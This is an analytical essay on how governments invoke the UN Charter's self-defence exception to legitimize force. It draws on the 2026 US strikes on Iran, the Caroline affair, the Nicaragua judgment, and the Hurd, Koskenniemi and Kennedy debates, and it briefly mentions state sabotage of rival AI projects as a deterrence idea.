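# How states use international law to legitimize force

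## When may a state use force, and to whom must it explain itself?

Governments that go to war almost always give a legal reason for it. Since 1945 most have based that reason on the United Nations Charter, which forbids states to use force against each other, with two exceptions. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, the US Mission to the United Nations told the Security Council in its *Letter dated 10 March 2026 from the Permanent Representative* (2026) that the United States was defending itself and Israel. Iran had already claimed the right to defend itself in a statement circulated at the Conference on Disarmament (2026), a negotiating body in Geneva. Scholars disagree about whether such claims restrain governments or mostly help them win partners, quiet critics and reassure their own officials. One can test any legal argument for force by asking whether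 it changed what the government did, whether it won partners, whether it reduced criticism, and whether anyone later used it against the state that made it.

The question now applies beyond conventional wars. Some strategists propose that states deter each other from racing to artificial superintelligence (ASI, AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) by threatening to sabotage a rival's AI projects. This scheme is called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A state that adopted it would have to decide whether to publish a legal case for such attacks, and past wars are the best available guide to what effect publishing one would have.

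### The ban and its two exceptions

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter bars all members from "the threat or use of force" against another state's territory or political independence. The ban applies whether or not anyone calls the fighting a war.

One exception is authorization by the Security Council, which has fifteen members, five of them permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). Under Articles 39 to 42, the Council may find a threat to the peace and, where sanctions would not be enough, turn to armed force. The drafters expected UN members to provide the Council with troops under special agreements. No state ever concluded one, so the Council instead authorizes willing governments to act, usually with the phrase "all necessary means" or "all necessary measures". Such a resolution needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it.

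The other exception is self-defence. Article 51 preserves an "inherent right" to it "if an armed attack occurs", until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. A state may defend itself or help defend another, which is called collective self-defence. Either way, it must "immediately" tell the Council what it has done.

Article 51 requires states to report the measures they take, but does not mention reasons. Governments nonetheless use the Article 51 letter to set out their official legal case, and D'Alessandra (2026), in *Operation Epic Fury and the International Law on the Use of Force*, reads the Article as requiring a compelling justification from the state that used force. The Article also requires states to report "immediately", which governments interpret loosely. The United States bombed three Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June 2025, and the US Mission to the United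 Nations reported the strike in its *Letter dated 27 June 2025 from the Chargé d'affaires a.i.* (2025). In 2026, ten days passed between the first strikes and the letter. In that second letter, the United States cited events from the seizure of its embassy in Tehran in 1979 to Iran's missile production, and accused Iran of "a cynical lawfare strategy". Lawfare means the use of law to gain an end otherwise sought by military means, though in practice people often use the word just to disparage the other side's legal claims.

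### What counts as an armed attack

The fullest judicial answer comes from Nicaragua's case against the United States at the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. The United States had supported rebels against Nicaragua's government. It justified this as collective self-defence of El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica, arguing that Nicaragua was arming insurgents in El Salvador and raiding the other two.

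In its 1986 judgment, *Military and Paramilitary Activities*, the Court separated the gravest uses of force, which amount to armed attacks, from lesser ones, which do not. It distinguished them by their "scale and effects", so a mere frontier incident is not an armed attack. A state can commit an armed attack by sending irregular bands across a border if their actions are as grave as an attack by a regular army. Supplying rebels with weapons or logistical help is not an armed attack, although it may break other rules. The Court found that arms had passed through Nicaragua to the Salvadoran rebels until early 1981, with little evidence of any significant flow after that. Under its definition, even a larger flow would not have helped the American case. For collective self-defence, the Court also required that the victim, rather than an ally, declare that it has suffered an armed attack, and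 that the victim ask for help.

A state may therefore suffer unlawful force and still have no right to use force in self-defence. Much of the argument over Iran concerns this gap. The State Department's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), named after the US codename for the campaign, counted well over 100 attacks on US personnel and facilities in Iraq and Syria between 2021 and 2024 by Iran's Revolutionary Guards and the groups they support. Just Security's *On the State Department Memorandum "Operation Epic Fury and International Law"* (2026), a critique published on an online law forum, replied that arming a militia does not make its attacks Iran's own, and that the department had failed to tie most of the attacks to Iran in the way the law requires. The department did assert that Iran had directed the militias' attacks and joined in some operations. If so, the attacks might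 meet the Court's standard, but this has to be proved for each incident.

### The *Caroline*

International law limits how a state may respond to an armed attack. These limits go back to a small raid on the Canadian border. On the night of 29 December 1837, Canadian militia under British authority crossed the Niagara River and set fire to the *Caroline*, an American steamer that sympathizers had used to supply rebels against the Canadian government. The ship drifted over Niagara Falls, and the raid probably killed one American.

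In April 1841 Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, wrote to Henry Fox, the British minister in Washington, that Britain had to show a necessity of self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". It also had to show that the militia, once across the river, had done "nothing unreasonable or excessive". The Squire Law Library's *A Return to the Caroline Correspondence, 1838–1842* (2017) reprints the passage. Webster did not believe Britain could meet these requirements, which included showing that a warning to the people on board would have been useless, that the raiders could not have waited for daylight, and that seizing the ship would not have been enough.

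Lord Ashburton, Britain's envoy, accepted the test and maintained that the raid had met it. Waxman (2018), in *The 'Caroline' Affair in the Evolving International Law of Self-Defense*, writes that the two governments agreed on the law and agreed to disagree on the facts. War had been a real possibility, and the shared rule let them end the dispute while each kept its own account of the raid. Jennings (1938), in *The Caroline and McLeod Cases*, credited the affair with turning self-defence from a political excuse into a legal doctrine.

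Lawyers now cite Webster's words mainly as the test for when a state may strike before it is attacked. The raid fits that use badly, because the British were trying to weaken an attack already under way. Waxman, drawing on Craig Forcese's history of the affair, points out that the rebels had occupied Canadian territory weeks before the raid and had shelled the mainland from it. Webster also wrote the test for an opponent he expected to fail it, not as a general code, which may help to explain why it is so strict.

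### Necessity and proportionality

Webster's two demands are now the conditions of necessity and proportionality. Article 51 contains neither, but the International Court of Justice requires a use of force to satisfy both under customary law, the unwritten law that develops from what states do and accept.

Necessity means that force was needed to deal with the attack because peaceful means were unavailable or had failed. The Court has applied this test strictly. In the Nicaragua case, it noted that the American measures began months after El Salvador's army had beaten back the rebels' main offensive, so the main danger had been averted without them. In 2003 it ruled on US attacks on Iranian oil platforms in the 1980s, which Washington had justified as a response to a missile strike on one ship and the mining of another. According to the extract in the Squire Law Library handout, the judges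 doubted that these attacks were necessary because the United States had complained to Iran repeatedly about minelaying but never about military activity on the platforms, and its forces had hit one platform as a "target of opportunity".

The difficulty with proportionality is knowing what to measure the response against. The Court has spoken of measures proportional to the armed attack. The State Department prefers a more forward-looking standard, which lets a state count a whole series of attacks and use the force needed to deter further ones, or even to end the conflict decisively. A string of rocket attacks on bases justifies a limited reply under the Court's standard, but could justify a war under the State Department's.

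### Striking first

Article 51 allows self-defense if an armed attack "occurs", which, read literally, means a state must wait until it is attacked. Many governments reject that reading, arguing that the "inherent" right is older than the Charter and always included a right to forestall an imminent attack. The International Court of Justice left the matter open in 1986 because neither side had raised it. According to the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Operation Rising Lion and the Right of Self-Defense*, the prevailing view is that a first strike can be lawful only if it forestalls such an attack.

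Anticipatory self-defence is force used against an attack that is imminent but has not begun, such as destroying a neighbour's armed bombers on the runway when they have orders to take off at dawn. Preventive force is aimed at a danger that may arise later. In 1981 Israel bombed the Iraqi nuclear facility at Osirak to keep Iraq from building a weapon in the future. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid. The United States explained that another state's military capacity "cannot itself be considered a sufficient basis for the defensive use of force" (quoted in Just Security). Most states and lawyers still consider preventive force unlawful. The 2002 US national security strategy called preventive force "preemption", a word that others use for strikes against imminent attacks.

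The answer then depends on what "imminent" means. D'Alessandra distinguishes a temporal reading, in which the attack is about to happen, from a contextual one, in which the state has its last chance to avert it, even if the attack is still some way off. The contextual reading has obvious appeal when a single weapon could destroy a city. But it also blurs the line between anticipation and prevention, since the last good moment to stop a bomb may come before anyone has built it. The State Department makes this argument about nuclear-armed missiles in a footnote, while stating that the United States did not rely on imminence to justify the 2026 war.

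### Going to war and fighting it

Everything so far belongs to jus ad bellum, the law on when a state may resort to force. A separate body of law, jus in bello, governs how the parties fight, including whom soldiers may target and how they must treat prisoners. It binds both sides equally. A pilot who deliberately bombs civilians commits a war crime even in a war of self-defence, and an aggressor's captured soldiers are still entitled to treatment as prisoners of war. Both bodies of law use the word "proportionality", but in jus in bello it means weighing the civilian harm expected from a particular attack against the expected military gain.

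The State Department's defence of the Iran war shows why the distinction matters. The department argued mainly that the United States and Iran had been in an armed conflict since at least June 2025, that the conflict had never ended, and that a state need not keep reassessing necessity and proportionality while a conflict continues. Whether an armed conflict exists is a jus in bello question, and the threshold is very low; the capture of a single soldier can be enough. Just Security objected that by this logic nobody could have called Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine illegal, because the two countries had been in conflict since 2014. President Trump had also declared the June 2025 war officially over. The department denied that it was confusing the two bodies of law and cited a 2016 speech by one of its former legal advisers, but the adviser was describing a state that had already "lawfully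 resorted to force" against an armed group. The critics have the stronger argument, because a continuing conflict cannot show that the state relying on it had the right to enter it.

### Who judges

Unlike domestic disputes, wars do not automatically fall under any court's jurisdiction. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if the states involved have consented, whether in a treaty, for the particular dispute, or by a general declaration. Seventy-five of the 193 UN members have such declarations in force, according to *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction* (Karsu, 2026). The United States contested the Court's jurisdiction over Nicaragua's case against it, lost that challenge, and took no part in the hearings on the merits. If a losing state ignores a judgment, the United Nations Charter lets the winner take the matter to the Security Council, where the loser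 may hold a veto. The International Criminal Court also cannot try leaders for the crime of aggression if they are nationals of a state that has not joined it.

The legal case therefore goes to audiences who are not judges and have their own interests. The most formal of these is the Security Council, which held two votes on the war on 11 March 2026, the day the UN issued the American letter. It adopted a resolution condemning Iran's attacks on Jordan and six Gulf states as a breach of international law (United Nations, *Security Council Adopts Resolution on Iran and Gulf States*, 2026). Thirteen members voted in favour, and China and Russia abstained. A Russian draft urging all parties to stop fighting failed, with four votes for, two against and nine abstentions (CGTN, 2026). The Council did not rule in either vote on the strikes that had begun the war. An analysis on Just Security found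 a broad consensus forming among international lawyers that those strikes went beyond self-defence. The Council's silence does not imply approval, since the United States could have vetoed any condemnation. Still, the United States, which had a veto and a contested legal case, fared better that day than Iran did.

In the General Assembly, every member has one vote and none has a veto, but the Assembly can only make recommendations on questions of war and peace.

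States also justify force to audiences at home. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a US president who sends forces into hostilities without approval from Congress must end the operation after sixty days. In its report to Congress on the Iran strikes, the White House (2026) listed advancing "vital United States national interests" among its reasons. National interest is not a ground for force under the Charter, but it is central to the test that executive branch lawyers use for the president's constitutional power. The letter to the Council left that phrase out and called the operations "necessary and proportionate". Sometimes the intended audience is narrow. The State Department published its long legal statement on its website in April 2026, almost two months into the war, but did not send it to the media, ThePrint reported.

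### How a claim can change the rule

These audiences also help decide what the law will be. A customary rule depends on a general practice among states and on *opinio juris*, the belief that the law requires or permits that practice. Since both come from states, when a government justifies a war, it is both defending itself under the rule and giving evidence of what the rule is.

In 1986, the International Court of Justice explained that breaches do not destroy a rule so long as other states treat them as breaches. If a government appears to break the rule but claims a recognized exception, its claim confirms the rule, even if the claim is unjustified. A claim to a wholly new right, however, may begin to change the law if other states come to share it. The Court found that the United States had made no such claim. American officials had objected to Nicaragua's ideology and level of armaments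 as matters of policy, but had not asserted a legal right to intervene on those grounds.

In 2018 the United Kingdom argued that international law permits force without Security Council approval to relieve extreme humanitarian distress, if there is no practicable alternative and the force is strictly limited to that aim. D'Alessandra notes that support for such an exception has grown somewhat, but the British position remains an outlier, and most states still regard such intervention as a breach of Article 2(4).

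The Court's approach keeps the ban in force when states break it hypocritically, but it does less to protect the ban's content. A government can stretch "armed attack" or "imminent" a little further each time without asking for a new exception. If other states do not object, the exceptions come to cover more wars even though the ban's wording stays the same. Some scholars go further and argue that the Charter, by listing acceptable reasons for war, licenses war as well as forbidding it.

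## How can a ban on war help a state go to war?

Ian Hurd (2016), in *The permissive power of the ban on war*, makes the fullest case that the UN Charter both restricts and permits war. Hurd, a political scientist, is less concerned with whether a given war was lawful than with what governments gain by calling it lawful. He concludes that Articles 2(4) and 51 together regulate the reasons for war but leave war itself available to states.

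### From prohibition to permission

Before 1945, European rulers justified wars by pointing to a harm they had suffered, such as an unpaid debt, a raid across the border or a disputed succession. Under the UN Charter, self-defence is the only reason a state may use force without the Security Council's approval. Wars for conquest, revenge, colonies or profit became illegal. So did wars of humanitarian rescue, as Hurd notes in a short summary of his argument. He counts this as a success for the law, since no government now gives conquest or profit as its motive. But when the legality of a war depends on the reason for it, governments also know which reason to give.

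People can sign contracts or cast votes only if others already understand what contracts and votes are, and Hurd thinks "self-defence" works in the same way. Other people recognize the category, so a government that places its war in it gains some of the support that people give to lawful acts. A government that cannot do so is worse off. States therefore benefit under the Charter from presenting their wars as matters of security.

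States have also extended self-defence to more times and places. The drafters of Article 51 meant the words "if an armed attack occurs" as a limit. Harold Stassen, a member of the American delegation in 1945, said that this "was intentional". States came to accept anticipatory self-defence anyway. They also claimed self-defence after an attack had ended, as the United States did when it bombed Libya in April 1986, some ten days after a bomb in a Berlin disco. Under Article 51, the right lasts only until the Security Council has acted, yet the states fighting over Kuwait in 1990 and in Afghanistan in 2001 did not defer to the Council, which then affirmed that they did not have to.

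The "self" in self-defense now extends well beyond a state's territory. It includes citizens abroad, as when Israel raided Entebbe airport in Uganda to free hostages. The United States has claimed a right to kill members of al-Qaeda and "associated forces" anywhere in the world if it cannot capture them. Hurd concludes that a threat to a state's interests now justifies self-defense, where the Charter required an armed attack, and that this brings the law most of the way back to the nineteenth century, when states went to war over harms.

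Strong states drive this change because lawyers give their practice the most weight when interpreting the Charter. The 2026 attack on Iran started an open argument about whether the law should change again. Law professors Yuval Shany and Amichai Cohen suggested that some Western governments' mild or even supportive response showed dissatisfaction with the ban, and that the law must accommodate those governments for a viable legal order to survive. CISAC's *Aggression, Plain and Simple* (2026) rejected this argument and called the war a clear violation of the Charter.

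Hurd infers that the ban is "infrangible", meaning that nobody can break it. If self-defence means whatever a state's security requires, then a state that fights for its security automatically complies with the ban. Hurd suggests that Machiavelli, who wrote that a necessary war is just, could today write that it is legal.

Hurd overstates his argument here. He mentions that the International Court of Justice rejected the American plea in the Nicaragua case, and that many people condemned the 2003 invasion of Iraq as illegal. He also concedes that claiming legality does not create it, that governments find it harder to act without a legal argument, and that the Charter makes some kinds of war more difficult. "Infrangible" is a fair word for what a government can plead, but not for what others will accept. Hurd also writes that the law makes force easier to choose, yet says his argument implies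 nothing about how often states fight. If the first claim is true, one would expect some extra wars, and he does not look for them.

### Is the ban dead, alive or merely useful?

The dispute is older than Hurd's article. Thomas Franck (1970), in *Who Killed Article 2(4)?*, pronounced the ban dead after twenty-five years. He blamed the superpowers' claims over their own regions and wars fought through infiltration and rebel groups, which made it hard to establish who had attacked whom. President Johnson had explained the American intervention in the Dominican Republic in 1965 as a way to prevent another Communist state in the hemisphere. Three years later *Pravda* defended the invasion of Czechoslovakia with nearly the same argument, that a weak link in the socialist system affected every socialist country. Franck concluded that states had usually put national self-interest ahead of their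 treaty obligations.

In *Force and the Charter*, a speech from the 1970s, Stone counted more than a hundred open uses of force by states against other states since 1945. He could think of about one case in which anyone had invoked the Charter's ban on force, and he thought even that one was arguable.

Louis Henkin, another international lawyer, replied to Franck in 1971 that reports of the Article's death were greatly exaggerated. Its purpose was to set a standard and help deter violations, and in his view it had done both. A count of wars can neither confirm nor refute that it deterred any, because the count leaves out wars that governments decided against. Showing that the law prevented a war requires evidence that the government wanted to fight and that the law, rather than fear or expense, held it back.

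Henkin wrote that few people believed the United States would use force against another country in the Americas, even after "sharp local deviation", if the deviation had no outside support. He offered this as evidence of restraint. Hurd reads the same sentence as a permission, because it leaves the United States free to act wherever it detects outside support, and it readily detected such support during the Cold War.

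Hurd does not side with Franck, however. Governments that no longer cared about the ban would not work so hard to show that their wars comply with it. Hurd and Henkin agree that the ban still matters but disagree about its effects.

Hurd's account has most trouble explaining legal arguments that fail. *An Unserious Justification for an Unnecessary War* (Just Security, 2026), by a lawyer who used to help draft such letters for the United States, reports that Spain and, at least at first, Britain restricted military cooperation over Iran because they thought the war illegal and wanted to avoid complicity. If legality simply followed the interests of the strongest state, its allies could hardly have used legality as a reason to refuse it help. The comparison with the past also supports Hurd less than he suggests. Another Just Security analysis points out that war was itself part of the international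 order before the ban. States now have sanctions, overflight bans and other coercive tools, but may lawfully use force only within the two exceptions. Even a broadly interpreted exception leaves them less free to go to war than they were before the ban.

In *How Not to Do Things with International Law*, Anne Peters (2018) reviewed *How to Do Things with International Law*, the book in which Hurd extended his thesis to torture and drones. She found it provocative and compelling but unconvincing on two core points. First, she argued that it offers no real alternative to realism, the school that explains world politics by power, and may even reinforce the view that law is power in disguise. Second, she objected that Hurd equates the "international rule of law" with the practice of justifying policy in legal terms. Under the rule of law, law binds the rulers too, but Peters argued that Hurd describes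 at best rule by law, in which rulers use law as an instrument.

Hurd has an answer to the charge of realism. Realists tend to think that law matters little, whereas he thinks that governments need it and try to get it on their side. The difference is real, but it would matter more if he could show that a powerful state had suffered for having a weak legal case. His dispute with Peters over the rule of law is partly about words. He calls legal whatever governments manage to establish as legal, while Peters wants a standard that holds even when they ignore it. Mary Ellen O'Connell (2025) keeps such a standard and looks at much the same behaviour. She argues that the United States and its allies have weakened the law's influence on every state by using force with only superficial legal support. On her view, permissive readings of the law weaken a restraint on all states, including the rivals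 of those that invented the readings, and Hurd's account leaves out this harm.

### What a legal reason buys

The most tangible gain is help from partners. A government that sends troops or lends an airfield has to answer to its own parliament, courts and voters, and may worry about complicity. Charles Dunlap, then a colonel and lawyer in the US Air Force, warned in *Law and Military Interventions* (2001) that the Air Force could lose vital basing and overflight rights if people in allied countries turned against the way a war was fought. He was writing about conduct in war, but a government that doubts the war itself can also close its airfields, as Spain's restrictions in 2026 suggest.

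A state that needs no partners has less reason to justify force under international law. When American forces raided Venezuela in January 2026, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said it was "not an invasion" and called it law enforcement, a phrase the US ambassador to the UN also used. Völkerrechtsblog's *The Life and Death of the Prohibition on the Use of Force* (2026) contrasts this with Iraq in 2003, when Washington and London offered arguments that were weak but designed to persuade other states. "Law enforcement" is also a legal label, but it was aimed at Americans. Two months later, in a much larger war that depended on cooperation in the region, the United States again invoked Article 51. The contrast fits the idea that governments invoke international law when they need something from other countries, though it rests on only two cases.

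A legal case also gives friendly governments something to repeat. Even if it doesn't convince them, it can make the question look open enough for a minister to decline to condemn an ally without appearing to approve of aggression. Over Venezuela, Washington offered its friends almost no argument based on the Charter. The German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, still called the legal assessment "complex" and said that it needed time, and the European Union called for respect for the Charter without saying who had failed to respect it. A published justification may therefore do less to secure this kind of response than governments suppose, at least when others are afraid to offend the state using force.

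Legal argument can move the debate from whether a state should fight to how. Once a government claims self-defence, critics end up debating how imminent the threat was and how large a response it justified. To reject the claim, Hurd observes, they must offer their own account of what the state's security required, and the government usually has better access to the intelligence. Later the debate may narrow to individual targets. NATO bombed Yugoslavia over Kosovo in 1999 without Security Council authorization, and the legality of the war remained in dispute while lawyers scrutinized how it was fought. Dunlap quotes the political scientist Richard Betts's complaint that NATO's lawyers became "its tactical commanders".

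The Council can similarly narrow its focus so far that it leaves out how a war started. Verfassungsblog's *Condemning the Counterstrike Without the Cause* (2026) questions the legal coherence of the March 2026 resolution against Iran for this reason.

Finally, legal approval reassures the people who carry out the policy. Dunlap quotes Michael Ignatieff, who wrote about the Balkan wars, on how lawyers help commanders by "turning complex issues of morality into technical issues of legality". A commander with doubts can at least be sure of not facing prosecution. In the American military, the Joint Chiefs' instructions require a legal adviser to review all operation plans and rules of engagement. Legal review can also restrain commanders. Military lawyers sit with the planners while they choose targets, because an objection raised after the plan is complete may force them to cancel the whole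 sortie. All of this evidence concerns the conduct of war, so it does not establish that legal approval makes leaders more willing to start one.

### Four tests

Henkin and Hurd could each be right about different wars, so settling their disagreement requires examining individual cases. Each of the four tests of a legal argument needs a different kind of evidence.

1. Did the legal argument change what was done? Good evidence would be an attack that a government postponed, narrowed or dropped after a legal objection, preferably in papers that nobody wrote for publication. A speech about respect for law is worth very little.
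2. Did it win partners? Troops, bases, overflight rights, money and votes all count, especially from governments that made their help depend on the legal position.
3. Did it blunt criticism? The best comparison is between similar uses of force with stronger and weaker legal cases. Silence from a state that depends on the attacker proves nothing about the argument.
4. Did someone turn it against the state that made it? A rival may cite it as a precedent, or a court or parliament may hold the government to its own words.

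Hurd is nearer the truth if legal arguments regularly win partners and quiet critics but seldom alter a state's plans, and Henkin is nearer if plans do change. In every case, the law's effect is hard to isolate because a state with a good legal argument often has a good political one too. Iraq's seizure of Kuwait in 1990 was plainly an armed attack, but it also alarmed governments that had paid little attention to Article 51, so the law cannot explain all of their support for Kuwait.

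### Lawfare

Law can also help a government's opponents fight, and much of the writing on lawfare began from that worry. Dunlap's 2001 essay brought the word into its current use. He was concerned with enemies who, unable to beat the United States in battle, tried to destroy public support for its wars by making it appear to fight illegally. He called this a "cynical manipulation" of the rule of law.

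In the 1991 Gulf War, American aircraft bombed the Al Firdos bunker in Baghdad, which the allies believed was a command post. Families of Iraqi officials were apparently sheltering inside. Dunlap maintains that the attack broke no law, but after pictures of the bodies appeared, worried coalition leaders stopped almost all bombing of the city. He feared that later enemies would deliberately create similar scenes by placing weapons in mosques or using civilians as shields.

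Nine years later, Dunlap's *Does Lawfare Need an Apologia?* (2010) defends the word "lawfare" against problems created by its popularity. It describes lawfare as a weapon that either side can use for good or ill. Dunlap's examples are now mostly American. Before operations in Afghanistan in 2001, the United States bought exclusive rights to selected commercial satellite images, so it did not have to use force to keep them from the enemy. Sanctions had so deprived Iraq's air force of new aircraft and spare parts that no Iraqi planes took off against the invasion of 2003. Dunlap also shares his critics' fear that pundits will use the label to smear ordinary people who take security questions to court.

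Orde Kittrie, an American law professor, divided lawfare into two types in his book *Lawfare* (2016). In instrumental lawfare, a state uses legal tools to get results that it might otherwise seek by force, as with the satellite images. In "compliance-leverage disparity" lawfare, one side exploits its opponent's greater respect for law, as a militia does when it hides among civilians because it expects the other side to hold its fire. China's armed forces openly use a similar term. Since 2003 their regulations have listed "legal warfare" beside public-opinion and psychological warfare, and its aims include presenting China's actions as lawful and an opponent's as unlawful.

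American officials have more often treated lawfare as something others do. *The National Defense Strategy of The United States of America* (2005) warned of adversaries who would employ a "strategy of the weak", listing international forums and "judicial processes" alongside terrorism in a sentence that Common Dreams (2005) reproduced in a hostile column. Peters's notes include a similar remark by President Macron. After France joined strikes on Syria in April 2018, he told the European Parliament that the strikes had ended a system in which the side of the law had become the side of the weak. Strong states can use law to go to war, as Hurd describes, in the same war in which weak states use it to obstruct them, as the Pentagon warned.

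In March 2026, the US Mission to the United Nations accused Iran of lawfare in a letter written to present a legal case for war. The Mission claimed that Iran acts through armed groups such as Hezbollah and the Houthis to conceal its unlawful acts and escape responsibility for them, and that it "falsely characterizes" any forceful response as a violation of international law. Each government publicly accused the other of breaking the UN Charter, but only the United States called this lawfare.

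Lawfare is hard to distinguish from ordinary legal argument. Motive doesn't separate them, because every government at war uses legal arguments to gain an advantage. Insincerity doesn't either, because it is hard to prove, and a government that doesn't believe its own argument may still have the stronger case. Dunlap's later definition is stricter than common usage because it requires law to replace military means. It covers a sanction that grounds an air force, but it doesn't obviously cover a letter explaining why bombing is lawful, unless the letter secures something the state would otherwise have had to seize, such as an airfield.

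It is more useful to distinguish conduct from legal argument. A commander who puts a gun in a mosque breaks the law to take advantage of an enemy who obeys it, and one can condemn that without first deciding who is right about the war. The charge about Iran's armed groups concerns this kind of conduct, whereas Iran's statement that the bombing was illegal is a legal argument.

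## Can international law justify almost any use of force?

Martti Koskenniemi, a Finnish professor of international law and former diplomat, would expect the United States and Iran each to have a legal case against the other. In *From Apology to Utopia* (1989), he argued that a competent lawyer can defend any action by a state and another can attack it. Lawyers call this the indeterminacy claim. If it is true, a government that wants to fight will always find a legal argument, so having one proves very little.

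### Apology and utopia

Most lawyers accept that rules are unclear at the edges. Words like "imminent" are vague, so someone has to decide hard cases. Koskenniemi's claim would hold even if every word of the Charter were clear, because it is hard to show that a rule is law in the first place. Critical Legal Thinking's *Martti Koskenniemi* (2017) traces the argument through the book.

There is no legislature above states, so a rule binds them because they made or accepted it. A lawyer therefore has to show that the rule fits what states do and want. But a rule that merely followed what states do and want could not restrain any of them, so the lawyer also has to show that it binds a state that would rather ignore it. Koskenniemi calls reasoning from the will of states "ascending" and reasoning from a standard above them "descending". Ascending arguments can be criticized as apology, for calling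 whatever the powerful do lawful, and descending arguments as utopia, for mistaking a moral wish for a rule that states have agreed to. Lawyers answer either criticism by switching to the other kind of argument, which exposes them to the other criticism.

A government and its critic could argue indefinitely about whether a first strike is legal without either making a legal mistake. Suppose the government says that its right to strike first is "inherent" and older than the UN Charter. The critic asks which states ever accepted so wide a right, and the government lists earlier first strikes. The critic answers that the conduct of a few strong states is not law, and that the Charter binds them whatever they do. The government replies that the Charter binds states only because they consented to it, and that no state consented to wait for its own destruction.

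Koskenniemi told Kipp (2026), in *The Difficult Target*, that international law's capacity to justify almost any use of force is a feature of its rules, not a defect. Without an institution that has authority to settle the dispute, he said, the law gives both sides only an understanding of what is at stake. EJIL: Talk!'s *On the road to Avila?* compares his thesis to the rule scepticism of the American legal realists, who attributed the uncertainty to the wording of rules. Koskenniemi reaches a similar conclusion but attributes the uncertainty to a different cause.

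Koskenniemi's thesis is that almost any war can be fitted to one of the permitted reasons, which is close to Hurd's view that governments learn from the Charter what reason to give. Lawyers still cannot say anything they like. A diplomat cannot tell the Security Council that a war will be profitable, for example. In *Epilogue (2005)*, Koskenniemi (2005) recalls that legal argument in Finland's foreign ministry struck him as both rigorously formal and politically open-ended, which textbooks had missed.

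### A vocabulary for soldiers and their critics

Harvard law professor David Kennedy reached a similar conclusion by watching how armies and humanitarian groups use law. In *Modern War and Modern Law*, Kennedy (2007) explains that a century ago lawyers drew sharp lines. A declaration separated war from peace, and a state was either neutral or a belligerent. The Charter replaced "war" with looser terms such as "threats to the peace", and detailed rules on fighting gave way to broad standards like proportionality, which fit on a wallet card. Red Cross lawyers liked being able to stretch these standards to protect more people, while military lawyers liked the room they left for a commander's judgement.

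The two groups now use the same legal terms but reach different conclusions. After Israel fought Hezbollah in 2006, Amnesty International called some Israeli attacks war crimes. Israel replied that a state may attack infrastructure its enemy is using. Kennedy thought the legal materials were flexible enough to support both positions. He made a broader claim about the decision to go to war, writing that it was "hard to think of a use of force that could not be legitimated" in the terms of the UN Charter. A government can claim that the territory it enters is its own, that local rulers invited it in, or that the enemy was about to attack.

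Kennedy still considers some legal arguments better than others. He wants lawyers to predict how people with the power to help or hinder an operation will judge it, and he faults the Bush administration's memoranda on detainees for analysing texts while ignoring reactions. By that standard, an argument that persuades none of these people is bad legal advice. *Of War and Law* also argues that the legal language humanitarians and soldiers share can go wrong for both, and he warns in his lecture that each side may come to feel that its cause is just while nobody feels responsible for the dead. Most of his evidence concerns how armies fight, where military and humanitarian lawyers attend the same conferences, and governments deciding whether to start a war have no such common profession.

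For Koskenniemi, the rule on self-defence was open to broad claims from the start, whereas Hurd thinks governments loosened it by using it, until a state could largely judge for itself whether it had grounds to fight. If Hurd is right, we would expect other governments to resist broad claims less today than they did forty years ago, while Koskenniemi's thesis implies only that states could always make such claims.

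### Two briefs on one air strike

Suppose State A and State B are not fighting, though B's leaders say A has no right to exist. B is building a research reactor under international inspection and will load the fuel next month. A's air force destroys the reactor. Both briefs below draw on arguments that governments and lawyers have made. The words in brackets show whether a step depends on a contested reading of the law or a contested fact.

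A lawyer defending the strike could argue as follows. Article 51 preserves an "inherent" right of self-defense, and that right always covered attacks that a state could foresee (reading). Webster's requirement of an "instant" threat suited a raid on a river steamer, but when the first attack could destroy a country, the test should be whether this is the last good chance to prevent it (reading). B is building a bomb. It has plenty of oil, it insisted on weapons-grade fuel when a safer kind was on offer, and it bought equipment for separating plutonium (fact). Inspectors come a few times a year, announce their visits and see only what B declares, so they would give no useful warning (fact). Bombing the reactor once it is running would spread radiation over a city (fact). A took no land and overthrew no government, so it arguably did not use force against B's "territorial integrity or political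 independence" (reading).

The case against A's use of force starts with Article 51, which applies if an armed attack "occurs", and none did (reading). Even governments that allow a state to act earlier mostly require an attack that is about to begin, and a reactor without fuel poses no such immediate threat (reading). Inspectors have accounted for all of B's nuclear material (fact). To make plutonium in quantity, B would have to surround the core with uranium, and an inspector would see it (fact). B is years away from a bomb (fact), so A had time to approach the supplier, the inspectors and the Security Council, and force was not necessary. Article 2(4) forbids force against a state's territory or independence, and also force "in any other manner" inconsistent with the UN's purposes (reading). If suspicion of a future weapon is enough to justify force, B may also bomb A's reactors.

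The choice of reading determines which facts matter. If self-defence requires an attack that has begun, A's claim fails even if B was certainly building a bomb. If it requires only that the strike was A's last chance to prevent an attack, nearly everything depends on B's intentions and timetable, and A's intelligence service holds much of the evidence. A government planning such a strike therefore has good reason to argue for the second reading. Koskenniemi's thesis explains why lawyers can keep arguing about "inherent" and "occurs", but it does not extend to factual questions that an inspector can check, such as whether uranium is missing.

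### Osirak, 1981

Israel destroyed Iraq's French-built Osirak reactor, near Baghdad, on 7 June 1981, and defended the raid openly. The Security Council debated it over nine meetings and heard more than fifty speakers. At the last meeting, recorded in the UN Security Council's *2288th Meeting* (1981), Sigvard Eklund, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said that inspectors had visited in January and found no nuclear material missing. Israel said it had also destroyed a hidden laboratory under the reactor. Eklund said this was a vault for the control rods and that the inspectors knew it well.

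Yehuda Blum, Israel's ambassador, answered with a memorandum by three French nuclear scientists, who calculated that Iraq already had enough enriched uranium for two bombs and that the reactor could produce enough plutonium for another each year. Eklund did not deny that the reactor could make roughly that much plutonium, but he said that inspectors would notice. Estimates of how long Iraq would need to build a bomb varied widely, and Time's *Attack* reported figures of one year and ten years.

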